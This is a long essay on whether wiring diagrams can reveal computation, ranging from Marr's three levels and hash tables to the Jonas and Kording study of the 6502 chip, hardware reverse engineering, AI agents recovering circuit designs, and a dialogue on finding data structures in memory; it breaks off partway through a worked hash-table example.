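# Data structure, algorithm or circuit: which level explains intelligence, and what a wiring diagram can reveal

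## The phone schematic and the levels at which a computing system can be described

An information-processing system takes in information, transforms it by a regular procedure and produces a result. Pocket calculators, telephones and the nervous systems of worms are all examples. Every such system has several correct descriptions. An engineer can list its parts and their connections, a programmer can write out its procedure and the form in which it stores data, and a user can state what job it does. Since the 1970s, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed about which of these descriptions would explain intelligence, and how far someone can work out the others from one of them.

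Much of the disagreement now concerns the connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Some researchers expect such maps to reveal how brains compute. Others use comparisons with phones and computers to argue that even a complete map would leave out the part that matters.

### What installing an app changes

A phone's schematic is the engineers' drawing of its components and wiring. When the owner installs a chess program, the phone becomes able to play chess, but the processor, the memory chips and the connections between them stay the same, so the schematic remains correct in every detail. What changes is the pattern of stored bits that the processor reads as instructions. Engineers call such a machine programmable because its behaviour depends on what its memory holds, which lets the same hardware do many different things. Rob Pike, in *Notes on Programming in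 C*, a set of short essays for programmers, traces to Alan Turing and John von Neumann the principle that code and data are the same, or at least can be. His evidence is the compiler, a program whose output is another program.

The schematic can still tell an engineer the limits on what the phone could do. It shows which sensors the phone has (a camera and a microphone, but perhaps no thermometer), how much memory it has, and how fast its processor is. The engineer can conclude that no app on the phone will hold a table larger than the storage or take a picture with a lens the phone doesn't have. But the schematic doesn't show which of the many programs possible within those limits the phone is running, so the engineer can't tell whether it is a chess program or a tax calculator.

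Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, points to a different part of the phone, the tiny chip that protects it against excess voltage. Such chips often have no software, and the placement of their wires and logic gates determines the one thing they do. A drawing of that chip, unlike a drawing of the main processor, therefore contains its procedure. Byrnes thinks the brain is like the protection chip, a machine whose construction makes it run one particular (and enormously complicated) algorithm. If he is right, it is a mistake to compare the brain to the main processor, as the phone argument does.

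The philosopher Alva Noë made this argument in a 2015 column for American public radio, *Making A Brain Map That We Can Use*, against the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's project of tracing every connection in the brain. If the brain is a computer, Noë wrote, then mapping its cells is as wrong-headed as mapping the atoms in a smartphone. He asked readers to imagine finding a computer on a beach, never having heard of computers, and charting how its pieces connect. The finder could not work out from the finished chart what the object was or how it worked. Noë concludes that, in practice, nobody can work out a mechanism without some idea of what the whole is for. He also thinks the approach may fail in principle, because the regularities that matter in such systems are higher-level, like those of the stock market, which nobody expects to derive from quantum mechanics.

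Noë's appeal to Turing is weaker than his beach example. One can formally specify a computation without describing any material, and Noë infers that a machine's material is irrelevant to which computation it performs. But the variety of machines that can add shows only that nobody can deduce a machine's parts from knowing that it adds. A connectome would have to support the opposite inference, from the parts to the computation, and Turing's result does not rule that out. That inference fails for the phone simply because the schematic omits the contents of memory.

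### Finding one name among a million

Suppose the phone's memory holds an address book of a million names, and the task is to find out whether a name the user types is there. The programmer has to choose a data structure, a way of organising the stored names so that certain operations on them are possible or fast. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. According to *data structure*, a dictionary entry from the US standards agency NIST, most data structures come with their own algorithms, for searching or inserting, which keep the organisation intact. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) includes the format of the data in its definition of an algorithm, which is a set of steps for solving a problem by manipulating data "within a particular format". A circuit is a set of connected parts, physical or simulated,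 that together do something. The implementation is the parts and processes that carry out the algorithm in one particular machine or brain, transistors in the phone and neurons in the animal.

If a million names are in no particular order, the app has to check them one by one, going through half a million on average to find the right one. If the list is sorted, the app can start by comparing the typed name with the one in the middle. If the typed name comes earlier in the alphabet, the app rules out the second half and repeats the comparison in the middle of what remains. Each comparison halves the number of names left, so *k* comparisons can deal with about 2*ᵏ* names. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty comparisons are enough for a million names.

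A hash table avoids even those. It consists of a row of numbered slots and a hash function, a rule that turns any name into a slot number. A toy version might number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, add them up, and keep the last digit. ADA gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and goes into slot 6, and BOB gives 19 and goes into slot 9. To find out whether ADA is in the book, the app repeats the sum and checks only slot 6.

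DAN also gives 19, so it collides with BOB. Commonly, either each slot holds a short list, which the app checks name by name, or the new name goes in the next free slot. The toy rule would work poorly for a real address book, because letter sums bunch together and anagrams such as AMY and MAY always collide. Good hash functions scatter similar names far apart. With a million names spread evenly over two million slots, and short lists for the collisions, finding a name that is present takes about 1.25 comparisons on average. With two million names, the sorted list needs a twenty-first comparison, while the hash table needs no more than before if the number of slots also doubles.

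A hash table finds a single name quickly, but it scatters the names and so loses their alphabetical order. It is no help to a user who wants every name between Smith and Smythe, which a sorted list supplies at once. It also needs spare memory. Adding a name takes little work in a hash table but a lot in a sorted list, where on average half the entries must shift to make room. Neither structure is better in general, because each is faster for some operations and slower for others. Either one can run on any chip with enough memory, with no change to the schematic.

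### Marr's three levels

Most people describe these distinctions using vocabulary from David Marr, who developed it after anatomy disappointed him. In 1969 he published a theory that interpreted the cerebellum's regular structure as a simple, powerful memory for learning movements. He later remarked that the theory, even if correct, did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. He saw the same limitation in recordings from single neurons. Physiologists had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this did not show anyone how to build a hand detector.

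In *Vision*, Marr (1982) proposed that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The first level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that turns the inputs into the outputs. The third covers how physical parts implement the representation and the algorithm.

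Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. It performs addition because of what shoppers expect: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr says that these conditions define addition, but they need one more, that two identical items cost twice as much as one. Without it, a till could cube the prices, add the cubes and take the cube root, charging $1.26 for two one-dollar items. His method still works with the added condition, because the argument rests only on facts about shopping and not on the register's hardware. At the middle level, the register uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on very different hardware.

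| Level | Cash register | Address book |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | The total of the prices, because shoppers expect prices to combine that way | Whether a name is present, because the user wants to reach that person |
| Representation and algorithm | Decimal digits; add from the right and carry | Sorted list and repeated halving, or hash table and slot calculation |
| Physical implementation | Gears, or wires and transistors | Any phone with enough memory |

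The middle row covers both representation and algorithm. For Marr, a representation is a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with the rules for using it. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary does the same for powers of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The choice between a sorted list and a hash table involves the same kind of trade-off. A data structure is a representation of stored information, so it belongs to Marr's middle level along with the algorithm that works on it. Choosing one narrows the choice of the other without determining it.

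Marr ranked the top level first. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers: "It just cannot ..." The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. A Columbia University lecture slide, *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory*, applies the remark to computers, which cannot be understood through transistors and their connections without the concepts of operating system, data structure and application program. Marr's original remark is milder than some of its later uses. He allowed that wiring can show *how* cells in the retina come to respond as they do, but thought the mathematics of filtering was needed to explain *why* their responses have that particular shape. He also doubted that anyone who probed single elements of a conventional computer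 would discern what they did, and two neuroscientists later tested this on a games chip.

He also did not think that naming a data structure was enough. He complained that early artificial intelligence researchers had treated particular structures, such as the property lists of the programming language LISP, as if they were theories of how knowledge is represented. On his view, someone who claims that a brain contains a hash table must still explain what the animal needs to look up.

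Behaviour can provide evidence about the middle level without access to the parts. A user could distinguish the two address books by timing searches as the number of names grows. Psychologists have reasoned about people in the same way. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, describes an experiment in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawn objects and asked whether the two differed only by a rotation. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the objects in three dimensions. This is the expected result if people rotate some internal description of the object step by step, although Marr later called that interpretation controversial.

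### Why programmers begin with the data

Working programmers tend to split Marr's middle level into data representation and algorithm, and to treat the representation as more important. Fred Brooks (1975) discussed this in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drawing on his time managing IBM's OS/360 operating system, when memory was scarce and expensive. He argued that invention does more than tidy coding to make a program small and fast. Sometimes the invention is a new algorithm. For example, replacing a sorting method that needs *n*² comparisons with one that needs about *n* log *n* reduces the work by a factor of some 50,000 for a million items. In Brooks's experience, though, the breakthrough comes much more often from changing how the data is represented. He mentions a compiler by the firm Digitek that stored its own code so densely that it needed no external storage. Decoding the code took time,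 but avoiding slow input and output saved ten times as much. He therefore advised anyone explaining a program, "Show me your tables, and I won't usually need your flowcharts", where the flowcharts are diagrams of the algorithm.

Pike turned this into a rule, "Data dominates", and cited Brooks's page. He argued that if the programmer has chosen the right data structures, the algorithms will almost always be self-evident. He thought four structures were enough for almost all practical programs: the array, the linked list, the hash table and the binary tree. He also showed that data can replace much of a program's procedural code. A parser can keep the whole grammar of a language in a table read by a fixed and fairly simple piece of code, so someone who studied only the code would learn very little about the language.

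The programmers' maxim works because a data structure makes some operations efficient, and a competent programmer who sees which ones can guess what the program does with it. Shown a list of a million names in alphabetical order, most programmers would think of searching it by repeated halving. But Brooks's reader has tables with headings, knows roughly what the program is for, and has seen similar tables before. An investigator with raw bits, or with recordings from neurons, starts with none of these. The maxim is therefore strong evidence about which description is most useful once someone has it, but it gives little guidance on how to get that description.

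### What the hardware rules out

Marr thought the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task. He called his levels only loosely coupled, which people sometimes take to mean that hardware has no bearing on the algorithm, but his answer to the question whether the levels are really independent was "Not really". His 1976 paper had four levels, including one for mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories, between the algorithm and the basic components. Its example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will compute it with an optical method that works on all parts of the signal in parallel.

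The need for a hash table also depends on the hardware. Marr distinguished memories that a machine searches by address from those it searches by content. A phone's main memory works by address, and a hash table uses the content to work out the address. A hash table would be unnecessary on hardware that could find a name directly by its content.

Whittington and Dorrell distinguish physical details that *serve* whatever algorithm is running from those that *constrain* which algorithms can run. The doping of silicon, the controlled addition of impurities that makes transistors work, is vital to a computer but excludes no algorithm, whereas finite memory excludes some. They suspect that most biological detail is like doping, and that most of the constraints come from a few simple facts, such as that neurons need to save energy and cannot have negative firing rates. On their account, these facts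 also tend to give single neurons distinct, interpretable roles, so an investigator may be able to infer the algorithm from what individual cells respond to.

Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with a small artificial network that has to sort four points into two classes. In two dimensions the classes occupy opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A third dimension separates them by an adjustable gap. When the gap is wide, the trained network uses it and needs only two internal units for all four points. When the gap is narrow, each point gets its own unit. The task is the same in both cases, and what each unit responds to shows which method the network has learned. This is a counterexample to the idea that parts can never reveal a procedure, but it relies on more than wiring, since the investigator also knows the task, chooses the inputs and watches the units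 respond. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their thesis about brains is "a long way from substantiated", and that researchers studying vision often do not even know what the task is.

### Four answers about what to explain

One approach explains intelligence by its data structures and algorithms, and treats neurons as only one possible way to run them. Byrnes expects the principles behind what brains do to appear in some future algorithms textbook. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's dialogue *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* compares studying brain recordings to searching for an unknown data structure in an alien computer's memory.

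Many anatomists would rather infer the algorithm from the structure, because they think a brain's wiring, unlike a phone's, is specific to what the brain does. Kleinfeld, Bharioke and colleagues (2011) argue in *Large-Scale Automated Histology in the Pursuit of Connectomes* that nobody can answer how the brain computes without connectomes. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette, a critic, reads Seung's book *Connectome* as also claiming that connectome and function are strongly related.

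Others hold that a brain's computation cannot be separated from its physical details, so no program could be extracted from a brain and run elsewhere. Brette comes close to this position in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), which argues that brains are not programmable. The book also argues that the division between adjustable settings and changing states is a feature of models of neurons and not of living brains, where the connection strengths are themselves changing states.

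The remaining answer is to explain the learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes a network's connections, and to expect to learn less from the finished structure. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They conjecture that the rules of development and learning in brains may also be far easier to understand than the connections those rules produce.

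## A games chip studied by neuroscientists and by engineers

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests Marr's doubt about probing a computer's single elements. Jonas and Kording treated a chip that ran home video games in the late 1970s and 1980s as if it were an animal's brain. They applied standard neuroscience methods to it and compared the results with what engineers already know about how it works.

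Jonas explains the choice of a chip in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists need the right data to test a method of analysis, but they need a working method to tell whether the data are worth having. Even for a fruit fly, nobody can check the answers a method gives. People designed the processor at every level, from the transistors to the software, so researchers can check the answers against a known design.

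The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?" Lazebnik imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range, and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. His test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken radio. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) emphasises the essay's call for a formal language in which biologists could make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. Jonas and Kording thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a nervous system, so they looked for something more complex that people still understood completely.

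### A complete wiring diagram and a working copy

The researchers chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had already reconstructed the chip. They dissolved the packaging of physical specimens in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles through light microscopes, and traced the wires and transistors partly by software and partly by hand. This produced a netlist, the complete list of a chip's components and the connections between them, with 3,510 switching transistors. Another 1,018 transistors only hold wires at a default voltage. The group could not photograph the layer that marks these, so they inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

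The group used the netlist to build a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. When it runs a game's code, it produces the game's pictures. This is emulation, which means reproducing a system's behaviour by copying its low-level parts, with or without understanding it. The simulator also requires a rule that is not in the netlist, for how a transistor responds to its inputs. On this chip the rule is simple and the same for every transistor. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists lack an equivalent rule for neurons, whose responses vary with their chemistry and are partly random.

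A complete wiring diagram and a rule for how the parts behave were enough to make a working copy of the chip. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the same information was also enough to explain how the chip works.

### The chip's architecture and the game's code

They hoped for the explanation that computer science students learn. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those signals might make the arithmetic unit add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the processor, and put the result back in a register or in memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-bit numbers, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Engineers call this organisation the chip's architecture.

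Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they called its "behaviours". On the Atari console, each game comes on a cartridge, a memory chip in a plastic case. As with the phone's apps, changing the game doesn't change the processor, so the processor's wiring can't explain why one game has a gorilla and another has aliens. The procedure Donkey Kong uses to keep track of its barrels is stored in the cartridge, and the barrels' current positions are in the console's working memory.

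An investigator could want to know the chip's architecture or the game's code, but the netlist contains only the architecture. We know the architecture is there because the simulator can run any of the games with nothing added but the cartridge's contents. Someone who had worked out the architecture would know what every instruction does, and could then read the game's code from the cartridge. Jonas and Kording were looking only for the architecture, so their difficulties show how hard it was to find something that the netlist did contain. They therefore can't support the phone argument's conclusion that a wiring diagram leaves out what matters.

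### What each method found

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring. They had previously written an algorithm to find types of cell in maps of brains, and they applied it to the part of the chip that holds three registers. It grouped the transistors by their connections and positions. One group contained transistors that store a bit from one tick of the clock to the next. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another contained transistors that connect the registers to a shared data line. In a brain, these groups might have looked like cell types. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups instead give real information about how its designers used it. The algorithm didn't identify what each group did. Jonas and Kording could do that because they already knew how processors work.

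Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip, much as neuroscientists destroy part of a brain to see what an animal can no longer do. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game. It did for 1,565 transistors. Damage to any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Damage to one of them probably stops a single game because only that game's opening code uses an instruction that depends on that transistor. Damage to the 1,565 was harmless only in this particular test. Some of them may be necessary later in the game, or forcing them off might have stopped it.

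Jonas and Kording then looked at the activity of individual transistors. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate changes with what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, with smooth curves like those in papers about the visual system. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the correlation arose because different stages of the game run different code and show different pictures.

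Jonas and Kording also got results that resembled data from brains when they looked at transistors together. In a sample of 64 transistors, almost every pair was only weakly correlated, yet they badly mispredicted how often many transistors would switch together when they assumed that each switched independently. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope it will teach them how the neurons interact, but on the chip the interactions are very simple.

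Averaging the chip's activity over small regions, as brain scanners and some electrodes do, gave rhythms that differed from region to region. Their strength fell with frequency in roughly the way that some researchers take as evidence that a brain is near a tipping point between order and disorder. The chip is not near such a point, and its rhythms are by-products of the computation that have little to do with how information flows through it.

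Jonas and Kording also used the regional averages to look for causes, with a statistical method called Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond what that signal's own past allows. This method did better. It correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the registers and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects arithmetic results. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Someone who didn't already know the design would have had no way to tell the correct findings from the mistakes.

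The last analysis covered all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used a technique that approximates many signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones, in this case six, and compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Two of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The processor could not work without these signals, but any processor of this kind has a clock, and finding it does little to explain how this chip adds numbers or decodes instructions. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand, because it gave the most interpretable results, and they interpreted those results using a list of known signals that no one has for a brain.

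### Whether the test was fair

The chip did very little during these recordings. The simulator ran more than a thousand times slower than the real processor and had no simulated joystick, so nobody could play a game on it. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, and some analyses used much less. They acknowledge that they were essentially watching the console start up, and that many of the chip's abilities never appeared in the data.

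Critics also said that the methods deserved a better trial. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the general point but did not think one group's failure showed what a whole field could do if it worked on chips for decades and developed specialised tools. Medical Xpress (2017) noted that the pair had not tried every existing method. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They call their use of the methods naive, and conclude that neuroscientists *would* not understand a processor with their current approaches, a weaker claim than that they *could* not. They suggest that breaking transistors would reveal more if the researcher controlled the code and made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

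Kording later returned to the same simulated chip and games with a better method for finding causes. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first disturbed each transistor and recorded which others changed during the next half tick of the clock, to establish which influences were real. They then trained a neural network to infer these influences from recordings of normal activity, using pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, and tested it on pairs from the other half. Real influences were rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch, so guessing at random would score about 0.01 on their measure, which reaches 1 if a method ranks every real influence above every false one. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality scored 0.13 and the trained network scored 0.48. The network did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which were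 not in its training data.

That is a large improvement on one of the original methods, but the network needed thousands of correct answers from the same chip, and those are scarce for brains. Even a perfect result would be only a list of which transistors affect which others, and wouldn't identify parts such as a decoder or an adder. Wang and Kording also found that influences change from moment to moment. One transistor near the clock line affected many others at one time and hardly any at another. Disturbing a different transistor had no effect, although it was wired to other parts. A netlist shows which influences are possible, but which of them operate at a given moment depends on what the processor is doing. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the 6502 recordings among its test datasets, so other researchers can now try their own methods on them, as Jonas and Kording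 had hoped.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that the original study left out experiments in which a researcher stimulates a few chosen parts and watches the rest. On a chip, Benster suggests, a researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same for a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates, and then for a small circuit such as an adder. After describing every module, the researcher could use the wiring diagram to connect them and might reach the engineers' account. I think this would work on a chip if the researcher knew which few dozen transistors to test together, but finding those groups among 3,510 transistors is a large part of the problem.

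### How engineers get from photographs to a design

Engineers regularly work out the design of chips they did not make, for example to look for malicious circuits or identify counterfeits. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this work, known as hardware reverse engineering. The first stage resembles what Visual6502 did. Engineers remove the packaging, usually with acid, then image each layer of the chip before stripping it away. The parts of modern chips are too small for a light microscope, so engineers use electron microscopes, which capture only a tiny area in each image. Software then joins the images, aligns the layers, and labels the wires and transistors.

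The next step is to recognise logic gates, whose function follows directly from their structure. Suppose two transistors are connected in series between a wire and ground, while a third part holds the wire at 1 by default. The wire drops to 0 only when both transistors are on. This circuit is a NAND gate, and an engineer can identify it from the drawing without switching on the chip. Most chips use a limited library of standard gate layouts, so software can often find gates by matching patterns.

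This leaves what the field calls a "sea of gates", with no names and no visible boundaries. A processor treats all the bits of a number in much the same way, and engineers use this to find the registers. The eight storage elements of an eight-bit register tend to have similar logic around them, and one control wire usually makes all eight load a new value together. Software can therefore group storage elements that have similar surroundings or a common control wire. Other programs look for clusters of gates that have many connections to each other and few to the rest of the circuit, on the assumption that designers build in modules.

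Once engineers have a candidate module, they try to identify what it does. In an adder, carries travel only from the lowest digit towards the highest. Adding binary 0111 and 0000 gives 0111, while adding 0111 and 0001 gives 1000, so changing the lowest input bit can change all four output bits, but changing the highest input bit affects only the top of the result. This asymmetry suggests which circuits are adders and in what order their inputs come. An engineer can then use a formal solver to check whether any input would make the unknown circuit and a known adder give different results. If none would, this proves that the circuit adds.

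The control logic decides what happens at each step, and engineers find it partly by looking for storage elements that differ from their neighbours. Its wires also form loops, because its next state depends on its current one. Software can try the possible states, or use a solver, to draw a diagram of which state leads to which. Combining that diagram with the registers and arithmetic gives something close to an algorithm, though Karadağ and colleagues found few papers that attempt this. The last step, which they call "sensemaking", is to interpret the recovered algorithm in the setting where the chip operates. So far only human experts have done this, by hand.

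Nobody knows how often the whole process succeeds. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 published sets of code or data and could reproduce the main results of only seven papers, or 4% of the 187 they reviewed. Most failures were due to missing files, so the figure reflects the state of the published research more than the ability of engineers, many of whom work in secret for governments and companies. Most algorithms for analysing netlists also assume that the netlist has no errors, which is unrealistic when it comes from images. No paper in the review dealt with the newest generation of transistors.

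The review also covers the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a kind of chip that falls between the phone's main processor and its protection chip. An FPGA contains a large grid of logic elements and switches, and a file loaded at power-up determines what each element does and how they connect. A photograph of the silicon shows the grid but not the circuit. Engineers have to obtain the file and work out its secret format, typically by making small changes to their own designs and seeing which bits change. They can then produce a netlist and analyse it like any other. So if memory sets the connections, even a complete drawing of the hardware can omit the circuit as well as the program.

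### AI agents and disguised circuits

AI agents now do much of this work. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the layout of a chip with about 1,900 gates and all internal names removed. The chip computed softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into proportions. In under ten minutes, the agent extracted a netlist, fixed an error in its own extraction, identified the main stages of the calculation, and wrote a readable design. The design's outputs matched the original's in all of the more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

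Zhou and colleagues would not accept this as a test of understanding, because a copy of the netlist would match just as well. Their benchmark therefore includes tasks that can't be done by copying, such as writing software to operate an undocumented device. Even passing these tasks doesn't always show that an agent understands the circuit. In one task, agents received a specification and a circuit with eight planted faults, and had to write tests that exposed them. With one version of the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol used a third of its actions to examine the circuit and passed in six of nine valid runs. With a version that described the circuit as a black box, it used only 2% of its actions to examine the circuit and passed in three of five. It had mostly built its own model from the specification and compared the circuit with that model. The samples are small, but they show that an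 agent can find faults in a circuit while hardly looking at how it works.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) guards against copying by requiring the recovered design to be much more compact than the netlist, as well as provably equivalent to it. The description "add these two numbers" is shorter than a list of the gates that do so, and writing it requires finding the structure in those gates that allows a shorter description. The method cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing the logic that feeds a particular signal, and gives them to separate agents. It succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and design, compared with 6 of 21 when a model received the whole netlist at once. Compactness is an imperfect measure of understanding, but it distinguishes an explanation from an emulation better than matching behaviour does.

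Chip designers sometimes try to prevent this by obfuscation, which means disguising a circuit without changing what it does. Zhou and colleagues tested two forms. One repeatedly rearranged the logic at random, and the other removed recognisable intermediate signals but increased the circuit's area by up to 25%. Neither made a measurable difference. When DeepSeek's agent had to repair eight faults, it fixed between 7.5 and 7.8 on average whether or not the circuit was obfuscated. The task may have been too easy to reveal a small effect, and the agents had a specification to work from. But rearranging the gates left nearly all the register bits intact, and an agent that simulated the circuit could still follow them.

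Logic locking gives stronger protection by adding gates that make the circuit work properly only when it receives the right key, which the finished chip holds in memory. A netlist of a locked chip shows where the key goes in but not the key itself, so it fits many possible behaviours. As with the game cartridge and the FPGA's file, the investigator lacks the contents of memory. Zhou and colleagues excluded such schemes from their tests.

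### Engineered chips and evolved brains

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said that one processor can run many programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and learning constantly alters that hardware. Brains have also evolved for specialised tasks, such as spotting an angry face, and have spare circuits that can compensate for damage.

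Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it gives the same response every time, and researchers can record and alter any part of it. If a method fails under those conditions, they see little reason to trust it on a brain. This argument is persuasive about size, noise and access, but less so about specialisation. An adder in a general-purpose processor serves whatever program is running, so its activity during Donkey Kong may have little to do with anything specific to that game. A circuit that evolved to detect motion does much the same job all the time, so its activity might reveal that job more readily. Jonas and Kording concede that studying single cells' tuning is arguably more justified in brains for a similar reason, although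 they warn that the apparent specialisation of brain areas may be an illusion. A chip with one fixed function, like the voltage protector that Byrnes describes, would have been a fairer test on this point.

Damage also affects brains and chips differently. Benster discusses an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons of young zebrafish and then destroyed small groups whose activity was linked to swimming. Some fish swam less vigorously, and destroying cells in one area thought to support swimming made the fish swim more often. Damage to the chip, by contrast, can stop a game from starting. Researchers can learn more about what a group of cells contributes from changes like those in the fish than from a crash. Still, Benster doubts that such an experiment on a chip would reveal how the chip works.

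Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, argue more generally that reverse engineering covers two incompatible activities, and that neither suits a brain. One is reproducing a substance. European potters spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and could judge their progress by how closely a sample matched the original in properties such as whiteness and translucency. The other is reproducing a computer. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to clone IBM's System/360, and had a machine by 1971. The clone was meant to run IBM's programs, but its internal parts could be, and often were, quite different. Similar parts are good evidence that two substances are the same, but poor evidence that two computers are doing the same thing, because identical laptops can run different programs. Very different machines can also play the same video.

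Guest and colleagues accuse many neuroscientists, including Jonas and Kording, of mixing the two. They say these researchers call the brain a computer, but then look for matching structures and correlations as if the brain were porcelain. The point about laptops is correct, and is the same as the point about cartridges. But the Soviet engineers could ignore IBM's internal parts because any machine that ran the programs would do. Someone analysing a netlist wants to know what the parts of one particular chip do.

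Their argument about design is harder to answer. In both of their historical cases, the copiers had information from the original makers. A Jesuit missionary sent home detailed accounts of how Chinese potters worked, and the Soviet bloc had IBM documents obtained through licences and espionage. Engineers who analyse an unfamiliar chip have no such documents, but they know how other engineers think. They expect standard gates, registers whose bits all look alike, and modules with clear boundaries, because human designers find those convenient. Brains evolved, so there is no reason to expect their structure to be easy to read. Jonas and Kording divide the 6502 into modules that every specialist recognises, whereas specialists still disagree about how to divide the primate visual system. Benster notes that nobody yet knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules.

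## A hash table seen only through an unknown computer's memory

Engineers who analyse an unfamiliar chip already know what an adder is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2024 dialogue, *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, is about an investigator who lacks such knowledge. Its two speakers, Red and Blue, disagree about how to study minds. Blue wants to record from brains, explain the simpler algorithms first and work upwards. Red, who defends Benson-Tilsen's own view, thinks this is a poor way to get the concepts people are missing, and argues this with a thought experiment about a computer.

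### What the investigator sees

Red first asks Blue to imagine working out how an operating system shares one processor and one memory among many programs. Blue may not look at the screen, type anything or read the hard drive. Blue gets only noisy, intermittent readings from a changing selection of cells in the computer's working memory, or RAM, where each cell is a capacitor that is either charged or uncharged. Red would even allow readings from the whole memory and the processor, which is closer to what researchers have when they study artificial neural networks. Red still expects Blue to struggle.

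Red then simplifies the task. The computer is running a program that uses a hash table, which stores each item in a slot calculated from the item itself. The investigator is supposed never to have heard of hash tables, but Blue knows about them, so Red gives the problem to an imaginary friend called Green. Blue has to find advice that would help Green solve it faster without giving away the answer.

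Red gives three reasons why the readings give a garbled picture of the hash table. First, the same computer puts the table in a different region of memory each time it builds it. Second, different data produce different collisions. Third, some programs pick a random number, called a seed, each time they start and mix it into every code, so even identical data end up in different places. The programming language Python does this with text to stop attackers from preparing many items that all collide.

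### Three names under two seeds

The toy hash function for the phone's address book kept the last digit of the sum of a name's letters. A version with a seed *s* multiplies the first letter of a three-letter name by *s*² and the second by *s* before adding. A seed of 1 gives the old rule. With a seed of 3, ADA gives 1 × 9 + 4 × 3 + 1 = 22 and goes into slot 2.

Suppose the program stores ADA, BOB and DAN, in that order, in ten slots numbered 0 to 9. A name whose slot is full goes into the next free one, starting again at 0 after 9. In the first run the row of slots begins at memory cell 400, and in the second at cell 730. (For simplicity, each cell here holds a whole name.)

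| Name | Slot with seed 1 | Cell in first run | Slot with seed 3 | Cell in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 6 | 406 | 2 | 732 |
| BOB | 9 | 409 | 5 | 735 |
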